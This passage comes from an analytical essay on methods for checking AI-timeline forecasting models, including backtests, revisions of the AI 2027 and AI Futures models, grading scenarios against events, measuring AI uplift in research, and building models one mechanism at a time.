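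Attention also helped get *AI 2027* checked. Almost a million people had visited its website, and titotal had been content to ignore the forecast until it kept spreading. Lifland also answered questions and checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. A small model that few people care about may get no such scrutiny. Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics in his July note on uplift but that no other person did.

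Interactive versions, such as the AI Futures Model's website, let people check some parts of a model without reading its code. One reader of the AI Futures Project's August update reported two puzzling results from the website. Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher was December 2028, a month later than his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which should include AI research. The Superhuman AI Researcher also arrived in June 2028 on one page but had a median of November 2028 on another.

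Both results could occur without a bug. A forecaster might adjust one milestone by hand and not the other, and a single run with median parameter values needn't give the median date of many runs. But the reader couldn't tell from the website whether these were the reasons.

### Testing a model on the past

A backtest starts a model in the past, gives it only the information available then, and compares its output with what happened next. In his February note for METR, Kwa says he would ideally do this but that it probably isn't feasible. His model is mainly about automating AI research, and there was very little of that before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports this, reporting that the code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

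If the earlier hand calculation is extended back to January 2023, AI does about 10% of research tasks at the slowest automation speed in Kwa's range and 0.4% at the fastest. With α at 0.21, AI would have raised research output by about 2% in the first case and by less than 0.1% in the second. Nobody measures algorithmic progress accurately enough to detect that difference, so we would learn almost nothing about 1/v from a backtest. We could learn more about β, the rate at which software improvements get harder, if good records of past progress existed.

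A backcast, which runs the model backwards from the present as titotal did, needs less data. Suppose AI could do 40% of AI research in January 2026. The hand calculation then gives 21% for January 2025 at 1/v = 2.8, and 27% at 1/v = 4.2, the slowest automation speed. In his discussion with Lifland, Kwa had assumed at most 20% for January 2025. If he was right, the slowest speed is only possible if AI could do no more than about 32% of the research in January 2026. This suggests that Kwa shouldn't draw the automation speed and the starting share independently, though it doesn't exclude the latest dates, which combine slow automation with a low starting share.

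### New equations or new data?

Forecasters' revisions are also a kind of test, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what caused them.

| Revision | Milestone | Old date | New date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model with updated inputs | AGI | 2040 | Late 2020s or early 2030s | Faster growth in compute and algorithms |
| *AI 2027* model to AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | New equations |
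| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | New measurements and a lower threshold |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | New measurements |

The second row shows the larger of two possible comparisons, a five-year delay. With exponential growth in time horizon, the *AI 2027* model gave September 2028, which makes the delay a little over three years. About three of the five years came from changes to the equations. The AI Futures Project attributes about one more year to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one to new parameter estimates. Of that last year, 0.6 years came from time horizons at an 80% success rate growing more slowly than the old parameters predicted. Only those 0.6 years clearly came from checking a prediction against events.

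Davidson's model moved by roughly a decade in the other direction with much the same equations.

New data will change the forecast of a good model as well as a bad one, but if new equations change the date, the old version was wrong given the evidence its developers already had. The new version could be wrong in the same way. The AI Futures Project corrected its December results within about ten days, which moved its forecast date for the superhuman coder slightly later, and it fixed another error in August. The last rebuild moved the date by three years, which a forecaster could use as a rough first estimate of how much a future rebuild might move it.

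The April 2026 revision mostly reflected new data. METR had published a new version of its measurements, and recent systems such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. The AI Futures Project had been using a time horizon doubling time of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

But Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time, and less if the doublings get shorter. So perhaps a third of his shift came from his new opinion about the threshold, not from the trend. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, a reader noted that the group's dates were now between its original ones and those of late 2025.

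In August the dates moved slightly earlier again, but the shift is hard to interpret because so much had changed. The AI Futures Project had added two new ways of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive, corrected its code and revised some parameters, but it still used its December projections of compute and staff. Running the old version with the new data, and the new version with the old data, would show how much the model changes and the new data each contributed.

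METR's later estimate of faster progress at Anthropic was a clearer failure for the August model, which had given that outcome very little probability.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario gives dates for many events, so people can compare it with what happens. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones can be worth making even when each is unlikely.

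The AI Futures Project estimates how fast reality is moving compared with the scenario. In April 2026, it estimated roughly 65%, which would mean the Automated Coder arrives in 2028. In August, it gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At a pace of 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

Some of the increase may come from changes in the grading. Before August, the group removed older predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, and began scoring uplift from public and internal AI systems separately. The score for AI's effect on research speed is low partly because the group has since lowered its estimate of that effect at the start of the scenario.

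The scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. So did its claim that Chinese AI was about six months behind, a gap the AI Futures Project now puts at about seven months. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring compute, which apparently hasn't happened. The leading American company is also secure against criminal hackers and insiders, but the group doesn't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level.

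The biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would think about AI. The group wonders whether it chose the wrong survey question to measure this. It may have, but forecasters who grade themselves will tend to raise their scores if they reconsider a measure only after it counts against them. Outside graders using measures chosen in advance would be more convincing.

A good score so far is also weak evidence for the scenario's most disputed claim, that AI research speeds up dramatically once AI automates coding, because most of that speedup comes after the graded period. After 16 months, the model's faster-than-exponential curve for time horizon is only about 1.5 times as high as an exponential curve, so a forecaster who expected exponential growth would have scored nearly as well.

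Kokotajlo treats the pace estimate as a fourth method that agrees with his other three, and he moved his date one month earlier because of it. But the methods overlap, because the group's own estimates of uplift go into both the grading and the forecast.

### What can 2026 measurements tell apart?

A measurement can test competing forecasts only if they predict clearly different values for it. The next table extends the hand calculation forward from 40% automation in January 2026 and shows the expected uplift at each automation speed.

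| 1/v | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.6x | 4.7x | 21x | End of 2028 |
| 2.8 | 2.1x | 2.7x | 5.2x | Mid-2031 |
| 4.2 | 1.9x | 2.2x | 3.3x | Early 2034 |

For July 2026, forecasts more than five years apart range only from 1.9x to 2.6x. Kwa and his colleague Rush disagreed by more than that about a single company. By January 2028, even a crude measurement would distinguish the forecasts, but if the fastest one is right, 99% automation would then be less than a year away.

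Better measurements would give more warning, but uplift is getting harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any study based on how long a task takes.

Epoch AI avoided this by looking at finished work. It had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for changes that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of contributors' days, the changes would have taken an estimated total of more than 24 hours, up from 2% of days a year earlier. This suggests uplift is growing, but the estimates give only an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

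Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure how much planning and checking people still did, only who wrote the code, so it would be a mistake to use 80% as the automated fraction, which would give an uplift of 5x.

The amount of code can be more informative than the share AI wrote. Kwa found that an eightfold increase in useful code implies a similar uplift whether code substitutes poorly for other research work (2.75x at an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5) or well (2.91x at σ = 2). If code is a poor substitute, only an enormous coding speedup could produce that much code, and that speedup would also free a lot of time for other work. If it is a good substitute, the speedup is smaller, but researchers spend most of their time coding.

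Unlike the code figures, a survey of working time could show which value of σ is right. Researchers who used to spend half their time coding would now spend 17% of it coding if σ is 0.5, 50% if σ is 1, and 83% if σ is 2. The survey would cost Anthropic far less than a randomised trial.

Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had come nowhere near doubling the company's pace of progress is less useful as a test, because both fast and slow forecasts predict it. At the middle of Kwa's range for α, AI doubles research output only when uplift reaches about 27x, which happens at the start of 2030 in the hand calculation. Kwa's July exponents require a 3.5-fold speedup of researchers, but he thinks even that would mean automating more than 90% of coding. If compute also grew eightfold in the meantime, AI research would be about five times as fast before Anthropic reported an AI-driven doubling.

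METR's later estimate for Anthropic, equivalent to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, is a harder test for Kwa's model. At the same middle value of α, that acceleration would require an uplift of about 12x, or 92% automation, which the hand calculation doesn't reach until early 2029. If METR's estimate is right and Anthropic is typical of leading companies, either automation is well ahead of Kwa's middle case or extra labour helps more than his value of α implies.

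Time horizon may become less useful just as the competing curves diverge. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have basically given up measuring it by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and time. He also said in advance that he would count it as evidence for earlier dates if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and for later dates if it only doubled. Readers of the AI Futures Project's August update objected that companies can sell more AI without it becoming more capable, but stating the test beforehand at least makes the result harder to explain away.

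### Adding one mechanism at a time

These checks are easier when forecasters build a model in small steps, because a surprising result then has fewer possible causes. They could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the decision that the forecast is for, and which dates would change it.
2. Build the simplest model that gives a date, and record how widely its results spread.
3. Add one mechanism, then adjust the other values until the model again matches present growth and uplift.
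4. Keep the mechanism if it moves the date by more than the existing spread or changes the decision. Otherwise leave it out, and note the size and direction of its effect.
5. Try the mechanisms again in a different order.

For example, with the constant-growth hand calculation as the simplest model, drawing 1/v from a triangular distribution over Kwa's range gives the date a standard deviation of about 1.1 years. The next table compares that with the effects calculated in earlier sections. The comparison is rough because the calculations have slightly different starting points.

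| Mechanism | Effect on the date of 99% automation | More than 1.1 years? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth falls to 1.25x a year in 2029 | More than four years later | Yes |
| Automation curve has a ceiling of 105% | Almost two years earlier | Yes |
| Software progress depends on staff and compute, with diminishing returns | Nearly two years later | Yes |
| AI helps design and make chips | At most about ten months earlier | No |
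| Automation speeds up research | About nine months earlier | No |
| Tasks can partly replace one another | About four months earlier | No |
| Labour and compute are slight complements | About a week later | No |

The third step matters for the row on replacing tasks because the effect in that row changes from earlier to later if the forecaster holds present uplift fixed instead of the automated fraction.

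A forecaster who judged parts of the model by size alone would drop the feedback from automation to research, which is the reason many people build these models. That may be reasonable for someone who only needs to know roughly when AI research will be automated. But a government deciding how quickly it must be able to respond afterwards needs a model that includes the feedback, and probably also the chips and the limits on replacing compute with labour. The procedure therefore needs the test about decisions.

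Because mechanisms interact, the order in which they are added to a model can affect which ones seem worth keeping. Early automation had a much larger effect in the *AI 2027* model than in Kwa's, partly because the *AI 2027* model lacked diminishing returns. Someone testing this feedback would have kept it in that model but might not keep it in Kwa's. Removing mechanisms from a detailed model is therefore a useful second test.

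Small omissions can also add up. Three mechanisms that each move the date five months earlier would all fail the size test, but together they would move it by more than a year. The notes from the fourth step let a forecaster see when this is happening.

The size test also depends on whether the forecaster's ranges reflect their actual uncertainty. A forecaster could justify leaving out almost anything by using very wide ranges, or justify 33 parameters by using very narrow ones. As measurements of uplift improve, the defensible range for 1/v should shrink. If the standard deviation fell to six months, both the feedback and AI's help with chips would be large enough to include.
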